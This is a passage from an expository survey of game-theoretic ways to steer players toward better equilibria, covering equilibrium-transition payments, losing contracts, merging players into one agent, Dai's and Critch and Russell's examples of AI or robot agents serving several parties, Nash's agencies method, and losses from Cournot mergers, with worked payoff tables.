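*Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers players who respond to what the others did in the previous round, as simple learning algorithms do. A mediator wants to move them from one equilibrium to a better one and pays them for steps they would not otherwise take. For each requested action, the mediator pays the difference between the payoff of the player's best reply and the payoff of the requested action, both measured against the others' previous actions. The motivating example is the switch from petrol to electric cars, which governments encourage with tax benefits and money for chargers.

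To see why the route matters, suppose two firms use an old technical standard. Sharing it is worth 3 to each firm, and sharing a new standard would be worth 4. Firms without a common standard get nothing. A firm can also support both standards at an extra cost of 1.

| | Old | Both | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Both** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **New** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

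The firms can get stuck on the old standard because a firm that adopts the new one alone sees its payoff fall from 3 to 0. To move both firms directly to the new standard, the mediator has to pay each of them 3, or 6 in total. It is cheaper to first pay each firm 1 to support both standards. Each firm's best reply is then to adopt the new standard, so the second step needs no payment. The total of 2 is the least possible. Paying only one firm to support both standards would not lower it, because the other firm would then adopt the new standard without payment, but the first would need a second reward of 1 to keep supporting both while the other moved.

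Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider could achieve the switch at no cost by making an off-path promise to pay 3.5 to any firm that adopts the new standard while the other uses only the old one. Huang and colleagues' mediator pays for the steps themselves, so the firms do not have to work out how a conditional promise affects what the other firm will do.

With many players, the cheapest transition is hard to find. Huang and colleagues prove that in the general model, where one row player faces many column players, deciding whether a transition is possible with no reward is NP-complete. In their proof, each column player in effect picks a set of three items from a list. The row player will move to the new equilibrium without a reward only if the sets cover every item exactly once, and finding such sets is a well-known hard problem. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost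 within any fixed multiple of the minimum, because when the minimum is zero, the algorithm would have to find a transition that costs nothing.

The problem becomes tractable if the number of column players is fixed, or if the number of actions each can take is fixed. For the general case, Huang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that may overspend by an amount that grows with the row player's number of actions and the game's largest payoff.

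### Penalties that the players sign up to

*Preplay Losing Contracts* proposes that players sign a contract before the game under which anyone who defects forfeits some payoff. The other players don't receive the forfeited payoff, so an outside party has to collect or destroy it.

The main result concerns an $n$-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Fix the actions of all players but two, in any way, and the remaining two must face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is then always better for each player individually, and any two players are always better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If each player has two actions, player $i$'s penalty has to exceed the most that $i$ could ever gain by defecting:

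$$r_i > \max_{a_{-i}} \bigl( u_i(\text{defect}, a_{-i}) - u_i(\text{cooperate}, a_{-i}) \bigr).$$

In one of the paper's three-player games, defecting always gains a player exactly 1. The table applies a penalty of 2.

| Who defects | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |
| 1 | 8, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 6, 4 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 8 | 5, 5, 6 |
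| 1 and 2 | 5, 6, 1 | 3, 4, 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 6, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Everyone | 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |

Without the contract, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. The contract makes cooperating dominant, and mutual cooperation becomes a strong Nash equilibrium even if coalition members can share their payoffs. For example, players 1 and 2 get 14 between them if everyone cooperates and 7 if they defect together. If players have more than two actions, ordered from most to least cooperative, the penalty for an action is the sum of the largest possible gains from each step down to it, plus a margin that grows with each step.

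Mutual defection can become an equilibrium again if the forfeits go to other players. Suppose that when all three players defect, player 1 pays 2 to player 2, player 2 pays 2 to player 3, and player 3 pays 2 to player 1. The payments cancel out, leaving the original payoffs of 3, 4 and 2. If two players who defect together also pay each other, nobody gains by being the only one to return to cooperation, so mutual defection is an equilibrium.

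The penalty formula can fail in games that are not prisoner's dilemmas. In another example, all three players get 8 if they cooperate, and two who defect against the third get 11 each. No player gains more than 1 by switching alone from cooperating to defecting, so the paper's formula sets the penalty at 2. But two players who defect together still get 9 each after paying it, which is more than 8. A penalty above 3 would deter them. A large enough penalty can make any profile a strong Nash equilibrium, because every joint deviation includes someone who has to pay it. The conditions on the game show when a penalty based on the gain from defecting alone is enough.

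These conditions exclude many public-goods games. Suppose ten players share the returns on all contributions equally. Contributing raises the total payoff whenever each unit contributed returns more than 1 to the group. But the theorem applies only if each unit returns more than 5, because otherwise two players who both contribute don't gain from doing so.

The players also have to be willing to sign. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a player cannot refuse and then take advantage of the others' commitment. In the example, if one player refuses when the others have signed, the players get 3, 4 and 2 instead of 7 each. A player might still worry about being penalized if something like a budget cut later makes them unable to cooperate. The paper therefore describes reduced penalties that never leave a player with less than their payoff in the original equilibrium.

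### Temporary players and added actions

A designer can also change who takes part. Dadush and Tamir, in *Achieving Good Nash Equilibrium by Temporal Addition of Dummy Players*, study networks in which the users of a link split its cost equally, so that a link becomes cheaper for each user as more people join it. The operator adds dummy players, which have no goals and go where the operator puts them. (The dummy players in Boolean games, by contrast, have goals but no choices.)

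Suppose ten users can each take either of two links, one with a total cost of 10 and the other with a total cost of 1, and all of them are on the expensive one.

| Situation | Cost of staying on the expensive link | Cost of switching to the cheap link |
|---|---|---|
| All ten users on the expensive link | 10/10 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| A dummy joins the cheap link | 10/10 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| One user has switched and the dummy has left | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

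At first, no user gains by switching. Once the dummy is there, a user can halve their cost by switching. The dummy can leave as soon as one user has moved, because that user would not gain by going back and the other nine now want to follow. In the end, each user's cost falls from 1 to 0.1.

Dadush and Tamir point out that enough dummies can always lead the users to the cheapest equilibrium, but finding the smallest sufficient number is NP-hard in general networks. Their model also lets the operator decide which user moves next, which many real operators can't do. An operator who misjudges the costs and adds too few dummies can add more. But the target outcome must be an equilibrium even without the dummies, so this method could not sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

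Polevoy and Schweichhart replace the dummies with real players. They ask which players a designer must persuade, bribe or coerce into playing their part of a better equilibrium so that everyone else will want to follow. Controlling all players but one is always enough, by the definition of an equilibrium. Sometimes no smaller group is enough, as in a stag hunt that needs all ten hunters.

Geffner and Tennenholtz keep the players and give them new actions. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins. If exactly two of them defect, those two take 150 each and leave the third with nothing. Otherwise each pirate gets 100. Nobody gains by defecting alone, so it is an equilibrium for all three to cooperate, but any two can gain by defecting together. The designer adds a third action, betray, which lets a pirate turn on a partner who defects. If the third pirate cooperates, the other two get:

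| | Cooperate | Defect | Betray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, 100 | 150, 150 | 0, 300 |
| **Betray** | 100, 100 | 300, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two pirates who plan to defect together now risk betrayal, because either could get 300 instead of 150 by betraying the other. Cooperation is therefore a semi-strong Nash equilibrium, which means that whenever a joint deviation would benefit every member of a coalition, at least one member would gain by deviating again. This is weaker than a strong Nash equilibrium, and it does not prevent joint defection if the pirates can sign a binding agreement not to betray each other. The designer also has to know what a coalition could gain, because the two pirates would still defect if betrayal paid only 140.

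Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this for any equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs. If the players have no private information, or their private information is independent, the chosen equilibrium is also at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium of the extended game. But other equilibria may remain, and in the stag hunt the theorem doesn't rule out the one in which both hunt hare, since it is worse for both hunters. Geffner and Tennenholtz cite experiments in which people choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but Skyrms's hunters have a good reason not to choose it when it is riskier.

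### When the designer is wrong about the payoffs

Charges are cheaper than subsidies if the designer sets them correctly, but they do more harm if the designer sets them too low. Suppose defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains a player 2, but the designer believes it gains only 1 and sets a charge of 1.5. Both players still defect and pay the charge, so they each end up with 0.5 instead of 2. A subsidy of 1.5 for cooperating would also fail, but nobody would claim it and each player would still get 2. Players who sign a losing contract with too small a penalty are harmed in the same way as those who face too small a charge.

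If the designer overestimates the temptation to defect, a subsidy wastes money, but an excessive charge costs nothing as long as everyone complies. A designer who is unsure how strong the temptation is should therefore set charges high, unless players are likely to defect by mistake.

Gradual payments let the mediator adjust to what it learns. If supporting both standards costs the firms more than the mediator thought, they will turn down the reward, and the mediator can raise it. The greater risk is that the new standard proves less attractive than expected, and the firms return to the old one after the mediator has paid for the first step.

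In a Boolean game, the designer needs to know the players' goals as well as their costs. A designer who mistakes a hard equilibrium for a soft one will collect the tax without changing what anyone does. Adiga, Kraus and colleagues study the case where the designer does not know the goals, and develop an algorithm for inferring them from how the players respond to a series of taxes.

When the outsider cannot observe a player's type, sometimes no promise of payments can make the desired actions dominant. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player has one of two types. If the opponent plays left, the first type gets 0 from playing up and 7 from playing down, while the second type gets 5 from up and 4 from down. The outsider wants to make up dominant for the first type and down dominant for the second. This requires paying the first type at least 7 more for up than for down, and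 the second at least 1 more for down than for up. The outsider sees only the action and must offer both types the same payments, so no promise can satisfy both conditions.

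## Merging players into a single agent

A merger changes who makes the decisions, unlike a tax or a payment. The merged agent bears the effects that its members' actions have on one another, and it can change several of those actions at once, which no member could do alone.

### The reduced game

Harrenstein and colleagues define a merger for any coalition $C$ in a Boolean game:

1. Replace the members of $C$ with one new player, $d(C)$.
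2. Give the new player all the variables that the members controlled.
3. Make its goal the conjunction of the members' goals, so that it reaches its goal only if every member's goal is satisfied.
4. Make its cost at each profile the sum of the members' costs there.

In the reduced game $G_C$, players outside $C$ keep their variables, goals and costs. Payoffs follow the usual formula for Boolean games, so the merged player prefers achieving the joint goal to any reduction in cost.

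The merged player's goal is satisfied only if every member's goal is satisfied. If one profile satisfies two of three members' goals and another satisfies none, the merged player compares them by cost alone.

With numerical payoffs, the merged player usually maximises a sum instead,

$$\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, u_i(a),$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets how much member $i$'s payoff counts. With equal weights of 1, a merged player in the prisoner's dilemma compares a total of 6 from mutual cooperation with 5 if one side defects and 4 if both do, so it cooperates on both sides. A sum lets a large gain for one member outweigh a small loss for another. A conjunction has no such exchange rate, so it needs no weights.

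### A merger that does what no payment could

Harrenstein and colleagues illustrate the construction with a new three-player game. Players 1, 2 and 3 again control $p$, $q$ and $r$.

| Profile | Players who reach their goal | Costs to players 1, 2, 3 | Total cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $pqr$ | 1, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | Soft, present |
| $pq\bar r$ | 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | Never an equilibrium |
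| $p\bar q r$ | 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 8 | Never an equilibrium |
| $p\bar q\bar r$ | 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | Soft, absent |
| $\bar p qr$ | none | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | Never an equilibrium |
| $\bar p q\bar r$ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | Hard |
| $\bar p\bar q r$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | Hard |
| $\bar p\bar q\bar r$ | none | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Never an equilibrium |

The bad equilibrium is $pqr$, where player 2 misses their goal and the total cost is the highest in the game. It is soft, so a tax could remove it, but side-payments cannot. If player 1 or player 3 deviated alone, they would lose their own goal, and no payment makes up for that. If player 2 set $q$ to false, their cost would rise from 3 to 5 and they would still miss their goal. Player 3 would save only 1, too little to cover the extra 2, and player 1 would not contribute because the change would make them lose their goal.

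If $q$ and $r$ both become false, however, players 2 and 3 both reach their goals, and their costs fall from 3 each to 1 and 2. Neither can get there alone. Once they merge, they have four actions:

| Merged player's choice | If $p$ is true | If $p$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ true, $r$ true | Misses goal, cost 6 | Misses goal, cost 4 |
| $q$ true, $r$ false | Misses goal, cost 4 | Reaches goal, cost 4 |
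| $q$ false, $r$ true | Misses goal, cost 7 | Reaches goal, cost 4 |
| $q$ false, $r$ false | Reaches goal, cost 3 | Misses goal, cost 2 |

At $pqr$ the merged player now gains by setting both $q$ and $r$ to false, so $pqr$ is no longer an equilibrium. Player 1 then loses their goal and can reduce their cost by 2 by setting $p$ to false. The merged player must then change $q$ or $r$ back to reach its own goal, and either change also satisfies player 1. The reduced game has only two equilibria, $\bar p q\bar r$ and $\bar p\bar q r$, and everyone reaches their goal in both. Merging player 1 with either of the others would also have removed $pqr$, since a pair that includes player 1 can move directly from $pqr$ to one of these two profiles.

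The merger of players 2 and 3 does not settle which of the two profiles they end up in. Each costs the merged player 4, but player 1 bears a cost of 1 at $\bar p q\bar r$ and 3 at $\bar p\bar q r$. If all three players merge, the new player counts player 1's costs as well and compares a total of 5 with a total of 7. Only $\bar p q\bar r$ remains an equilibrium. (The published example names $pq\bar r$ as a soft equilibrium after this merger, but it cannot be one, because only player 2 reaches their goal there. The profile meant must be $\bar p q\bar r$.)

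### Why hard equilibria can disappear

The profile $\bar p\bar q r$ was a hard equilibrium of the original game, so no tax or payment could have removed it, but merging all three players did. Harrenstein and colleagues observe that a hard equilibrium of the original game need not be an equilibrium of the reduced game (Observation 14).

Players 2 and 3 must both change their variables to get from $\bar p\bar q r$ to the lower-cost $\bar p q\bar r$, and whichever moved first would have an unsatisfied goal until the other followed. The merged player makes both changes in one move.

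By Proposition 15, a profile is a hard equilibrium of the fully merged game exactly when it is the only profile that satisfies every player's goal, so the game has at most one hard equilibrium. The proof applies the earlier test for hard equilibria to a game with one player. That player must achieve the joint goal at the profile and miss it after any change of action. Since the player controls every variable, a change of action can lead to any other profile, so every other profile must fail the joint goal.

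In the example, two profiles satisfy everyone, so neither is hard after the merger. The remaining equilibrium, $\bar p q\bar r$, is now soft, and an extra charge of more than 2 on it would move the merged player to $\bar p\bar q r$. A merger can therefore make a game respond to taxes when it did not before.

The proposition also removes the exception for dummy players. In the original game, a fish farmer with no choices to make can fail to achieve their goal at a hard equilibrium. Once all the players merge, the farmer's goal is part of the joint goal, so a profile that doesn't satisfy it cannot be a hard equilibrium.

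### Coalitions with compatible goals

A coalition is compatible if some profile satisfies all its members' goals at once. Harrenstein and colleagues believe mergers should focus on such coalitions, and suggest that compatibility could even be required for merging. The factory that wants to discharge effluent and the fish farmer who wants clean water would not be compatible.

One result about compatibility, Proposition 16, covers the merger of all players. If all the players' goals are compatible, the merged game has at least one equilibrium, and every equilibrium satisfies every goal, because the merged player picks a lowest-cost profile among those that satisfy everyone. An equilibrium would exist even if the goals were incompatible, since a single player with finitely many actions always has a best one, but compatibility is needed to guarantee that everyone reaches their goal.

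The guarantee does not extend to smaller coalitions, which Harrenstein and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose players 1 and 2 both want $r$ to be true, but player 3 controls $r$ and saves money by setting it to false. Players 1 and 2 are compatible, but merging doesn't help them. The reduced game may not even have an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 want $p$ to match $r$, and player 3 wants $p$ and $r$ to differ, someone always wants to change their choice, just as before the merger.

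Checking compatibility can also be slow, because it amounts to deciding whether a logical formula can be true, another problem that no known method always solves quickly.

### Setting the weights

Merging players with numerical payoffs requires weighting those payoffs, and the weights determine who benefits. Let the row player's weight in the prisoner's dilemma be $w$ and the column player's $1-w$. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 to the merged player. If row defects and column cooperates, row gets 4 and column gets 1, which is worth $4w + (1-w) = 1 + 3w$ to the merged player. This is more than 3 if $w$ is above 2/3. The merged player would then choose this outcome, so column, who gets 2 without a merger, would refuse to join. By symmetry, row would refuse if $w$ were below 1/3. Any weight in between leads to mutual cooperation, which gives both players 3.

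In a forum comment on bargaining, Treutlein points out that any positive weights lead to a Pareto optimal outcome, so the parties can't choose weights based on efficiency alone. Adding up their payoffs without weights doesn't avoid the choice, because the sum depends on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all of column's payoffs by 10 doesn't change column's preferences, but the merged player now compares 3 + 30 = 33 from mutual cooperation with 1 + 40 = 41 if column alone defects, and chooses the second. Row then gets 1, which is less than it would have gotten without the merger.

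One solution is *relative utilitarianism*, which *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes as rescaling the utility functions so that the gap between the best and the worst outcome is the same for every player. This would undo the multiplication by 10 and restore mutual cooperation. But the method is less appealing if the set of outcomes can vary. Suppose we add an outcome that neither player would ever choose, in which row would get −26. Row's payoffs now span 30 instead of 3, so row's weight falls to a tenth of what it was, and the merged player again has row cooperate alone.

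If utility is transferable, the parties can decide what the merged player does separately from how they share the result. The merged player maximises the unweighted sum of their utilities, which is at most 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, and each former player receives a share. Each needs at least 2 to agree to the merger, which leaves 2 to bargain over. Companies that merge can do this with money. If the parties cannot transfer what they care about, the weights on their utilities have to determine both what the merged player does and how much each party benefits.

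### A merger that fixed weights cannot produce

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 post to a mailing list on AI, Wei Dai suggested that AIs which merged would maximise a weighted average of their original utility functions. Sometimes, though, no fixed weights give every party enough reason to agree. Dai (2008) then gave two examples in which such a merger fails, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*.

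One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they have a reason to cooperate because both can fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

Suppose a merged AI would have an 80 per cent chance of success with paperclips and a 90 per cent chance with staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will always make staples. The paperclip AI can predict this, so it will not join. Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses, unless they are 9/17 for paperclips and 8/17 for staples, which makes the two projects equal in value. The merged AI would then be willing to choose by tossing a coin, but it would be just as willing to choose without one. The slightest change in either chance of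 success would make it always choose the same product.

Both parties want an agent that prefers the coin toss to either project. Standard decision theory rules this out, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities and so cannot be higher than all of them. Dai concludes that two AIs that are rational in the standard sense may agree to merge only if the resulting AI is not rational in that sense, and that decision theory needs a broader idea of rationality for agents that represent groups.

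The parties could instead toss the coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. That AI would be a standard expected-utility maximiser, but the merger agreement as a whole would not be, and the loser would have an incentive to break it. The parties must therefore hand over control before the toss for the deal to work. The odds need not be even. Dai asks for close to a 50 per cent chance for each party, but an AI that expected to lose a war might accept less.

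### Members with different beliefs

In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs one dollar, which is worth 2 to them if spent elsewhere, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from a try and would leave the safe alone. Knowing this, the two AIs refuse to merge.

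In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what an agent has to do to serve people whose beliefs differ. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

| Rule for the robot | Alice expects | Bob expects |
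|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Alice gets it if it is red, Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the second rule, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow it. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the cake whatever its colour, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. Between those weights, the robot always splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two options, but Critch and Russell prove that at least one of Alice and Bob would still expect less than 27.

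If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, a fixed weighted sum would be enough. This is a famous theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. With different beliefs, Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the weights move with the evidence. After observing $o$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o, a].$$

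Here $P_1(o)$ is the probability that the first person gave to the observation in advance, and $E_1[U_1 \mid o, a]$ is their expected utility under their own beliefs. The person who predicted the observation better gains influence. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights change to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Alice now has more than 2/3 of the weight, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60 per cent sure of their colours, the weights would have stayed close enough for the robot to split it, and the bet would have been worth just 18 to each.

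Under this rule, the merged AI judges each guess at the safe's combination by the beliefs of the AI that made it. If the contents go to whichever AI was right, each guess is worth 2.7, so the merged AI tries both combinations and the obstacle to merging disappears. Critch and Russell also show that such an agent is closer to a standard expected-utility maximiser than it looks. It acts as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in, one that works as Alice believes and where only her utility counts, or one that works as Bob believes and where only his does.

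The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The deal also has to hold after the bets are settled. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the robot and would like to change its instructions.

### Agreement that rests on a disagreement

A merged agent with fixed weights and a single set of beliefs faces a more general problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts results by Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and by Mongin in the 1990s, which show that if a group's members have different beliefs, and the group must be a standard expected-utility maximiser that follows every preference they all share, it ends up following one member alone. The paper proves a similar result for a more general class of preferences, so treating beliefs more flexibly is not enough to avoid the problem.

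One response is to ask whether a group should always follow a shared preference. Suppose a factory owner and a fish farmer both support a new dam. The factory owner wants the river higher and expects the dam to raise it, while the fish farmer wants the river lower and expects the dam to lower it. They agree only because they differ in both what they want and what they expect, and at least one of them is wrong about the dam's effect. Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

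Alice and Bob's bet is of the same kind. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the bet gives them 30 in total, while splitting the cake gives them 40. An outsider who cared about their total utility would split it. But if Alice and Bob can choose between sharing a robot and having one each, the promise of 27 may persuade them to share. Critch and Russell's rule therefore has the advantage when a merger is voluntary, but a government that merges two agencies by decree has less reason to let them bet.

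*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) offers a compromise in which the group must respect unanimous preferences only where the members' tastes are the same. Their beliefs may still differ, for example if one member gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3. This avoids the impossibility, but players whose interests differ have more need of a merger.

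Averaging the members' beliefs can also waste information. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race, and then one member learns that horse 1 will not win and the other learns that horse 2 will not. Each member gives horse 3 a 50 per cent chance, and so does the average of their beliefs. Yet together they have enough information to know that horse 3 will win. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* notes that the geometric mean does better in a case like this. It multiplies the members' probabilities, so a horse that either member has ruled out gets zero, and horse 3 gets 100 per cent. But if the members disagree for reasons other than information, as the two AIs do about the safe, the same method can leave no possible outcome. If each AI rules out the other's combination, the geometric mean rules out both.

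### Accepting an agent

Players can also hand over control without agreeing on an objective. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) models coalitions in which one player accepts another as its agent. The agent then acts for both players but can still pursue its own interests, and only the prospect of playing again keeps it from taking everything.

In Nash's model, three players can share a payoff of 1 if they all end up under one agent. They get there through two elections in each round of play:

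1. Each player may vote to accept one of the others as agent. If there are several votes, chance picks one of them to take effect. If nobody votes, the election is usually repeated, but there is a small chance that the round ends and everyone gets nothing.
2. The agent, who now represents two players, and the remaining player can each vote to accept the other. If this election finally fails, the two players in the coalition split whatever their pair is worth, and the third gets nothing.
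3. A player who wins the second election becomes the agent for all three and divides the payoff of 1 as they like.

A vote of acceptance looks altruistic, because the voter gives up all control over that round. To protect themselves, players make their votes depend on how agents have treated them. In the second election, a player sets a demand $d$, looks at the amount $u$ that the other would allocate to them, and accepts with probability

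$$\frac{A}{1+A}, \qquad \text{where } A = e^{(u-d)/\varepsilon}.$$

If the allocation equals the demand, this probability is 1/2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an agent who gives 0.1 more than the demand is accepted about 88 per cent of the time, and one who gives 0.1 less is accepted about 12 per cent of the time. An agent who keeps too much in one round will therefore rarely be elected in later ones.

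Nash and his assistants computed equilibria of the repeated game, which has 39 strategic choices to solve for. When each pair of players was worth 1/5 and $\varepsilon$ was 1/20 or less, the players obtained at least 90 per cent of the available payoff. They did not have to accept one another often to do this, and the more likely a failed election was to be repeated, the more rarely they could accept and still do well.

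The equilibria also divided the payoff quite evenly. The table shows what player 3 gets when players 1 and 2 are the only pair with any value. The Shapley value and the nucleolus are two standard formulas for dividing a coalition's payoff. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount they add to the coalitions they join.

| Worth of players 1 and 2 as a pair | Nash's model | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
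|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The method works less well when pairs of players are worth a lot. Once players 1 and 2 were worth more than about 0.7 as a pair, the equations gave player 3 a negative probability of accepting their agent, which suggests that player 3 no longer gained by accepting. If every pair is worth more than about 0.8, Nash expects that any two players could form a lasting alliance and take most of the payoff.

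Nash also spent more than a year trying to replace the elected player with a robotic attorney, built to serve the players it represented. This worked with two players but not with three, because two of them had too much to gain by hiring the attorney and leaving the third out. He later thought the design lacked the competition with other lawyers that makes real lawyers serve their clients.

People cooperated well when they tried the elections in a laboratory. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), groups of three played a fixed number of rounds with pairs of different strengths. In a single round, a strong player who became agent often took roughly the larger share that the Shapley value and the nucleolus would give. Over all the rounds, however, the differences between players were small, and an equal division was the best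 prediction for about 80 per cent of the groups. Groups tended to vote out selfish agents, however strong they were.

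## Mergers that leave members or outsiders worse off

When only some players merge, the others may change what they do in response. The merger can then replace a bad equilibrium with one that is worse for the merged players. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) gives a three-player example in which players 1 and 2 face a prisoner's dilemma as long as player 3 plays left.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays left | Player 3 plays right |
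|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 2, 2, 1 | −1, 0.5, 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 4, 0, 1 | 0.5, −1, 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 4, 1 | 0.5, −1, 0 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

Without a merger, the only equilibrium is for players 1 and 2 to defect and player 3 to play left. If players 1 and 2 merge, they maximise their total payoff. When player 3 plays left, the pair gets 6 by cooperating and 4 from any other choice. When player 3 plays right, the pair gets 0 by cooperating and −0.5 otherwise. The pair therefore always cooperates. Player 3 responds by playing right, which leaves the pair with 0 instead of 4.

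If the merged player could commit to defecting, player 3 would stay with left and the pair would keep the 4. But without that commitment, player 3 knows that the merged player does better by cooperating.

Economists call a group like this a disadvantageous syndicate. Cave traces the idea to Robert Aumann, who found examples in a model of markets in 1973. In 1974, Postlewaite and Rosenthal gave an example meant to make the disadvantage more obvious.

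### Why two merging firms can lose money

In the best-known case, firms each choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's 1838 model. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that such firms can lower their joint profit by merging.

Suppose identical firms have a constant cost per unit, and the price exceeds this cost by $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. If a firm's rivals produce $R$ in total, the firm earns $q(12 - R - q)$ from producing $q$, so its best choice is $q = (12 - R)/2$. With $n$ firms, each therefore produces $12/(n+1)$ in equilibrium. The profit per unit is also $12/(n+1)$, so each firm earns $(12/(n+1))^2$.

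Three firms produce 3 each and earn 9 each. If two of them merge, the merged firm has no cost advantage over the outsider, so the market has two equal firms. Each produces 4 and earns 16. The merging firms' joint profit falls from 18 to 16, while the outsider's rises from 9 to 16.

In the working version of the article, *Losses from Merger* (1980), Salant and colleagues split the change in profit into two parts. The merged firm gains by cutting its output, then loses when the outsider increases its output.

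| Stage | Merging firms' output | Outsider's output | Price above cost | Merging firms' profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Merged firm cuts output | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| New equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

When the two firms were separate, neither considered that its output lowered the price the other received. The merged firm takes this into account, so it produces less than the two did together. This cut would be profitable if the outsider kept producing 3, but the higher price gives the outsider a reason to produce more.

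The merged firm could earn 18 again if both sides kept their old outputs, but this is not an equilibrium because the merged firm would gain by cutting its output.

### The 80 per cent condition

Suppose $k$ of $n$ firms merge, which leaves $n-k+1$ firms in the market. The merged firm earns $(12/(n-k+2))^2$, whereas its members together earned $k(12/(n+1))^2$ before. They lose from merging if

$$k(n-k+2)^2 > (n+1)^2.$$

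The 12 cancels out, so the condition does not depend on the size of the market. To find the break-even point, set the two sides equal. One solution is $k=1$, where nobody has merged. Dividing by $k-1$ leaves

$$k^2 - (2n+3)k + (n+1)^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k^* = \frac{2n+3-\sqrt{4n+5}}{2}.$$

The other solution is larger than $n$. A merger is profitable only if it includes more than $k^*$ firms.

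| Firms in the market | Break-even number $k^*$ | Smallest profitable merger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.44 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.15 | 9 |
| 20 | 16.89 | 17 |
| 100 | 91.44 | 92 |

The break-even merger size $k^*$ is lowest as a share of the number of firms when there are five, where it is exactly 80 per cent. If four of the five merge, they earn 16 together, the same as before. With any other number of firms, the break-even share is higher. With 2,500 firms, even a merger of 98 per cent of them would reduce the merging firms' joint profit.

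A merger of all the firms is always profitable, but adding firms to a small merger can make it less profitable. With 12 firms, a merger of seven loses more than any smaller merger.

These results assume that merging saves no costs. If each plant has a fixed cost, the merged firm in the three-firm example can close one of its plants, and it gains from the merger if doing so saves more than 2. The type of competition matters too. If firms set prices for similar but not identical products, outsiders usually respond to a merger by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firm.

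Commitment can also make a merger profitable. Ferrarese (2017), in *Endogenous Mergers and Leadership Acquisition in Cournot Oligopolies*, assumes that a merged firm becomes the market leader, choosing its output first while the others respond. With four firms and the same demand as above, two that merge would produce 6, and each outsider would respond by producing 2. The pair's profit rises from 11.52 to 12, and each outsider's falls from 5.76 to 4. Ferrarese cites experiments by Huck, Konrad, Müller and Normann in which merged firms produced more than the Cournot model predicts, almost as much as a leader would. The participants may have raised output because they feared the merger would otherwise be unprofitable.

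### Giving up a seat at the table

Merging can also weaken the members' bargaining position. John Harsanyi described this as the joint-bargaining paradox. It arises under the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

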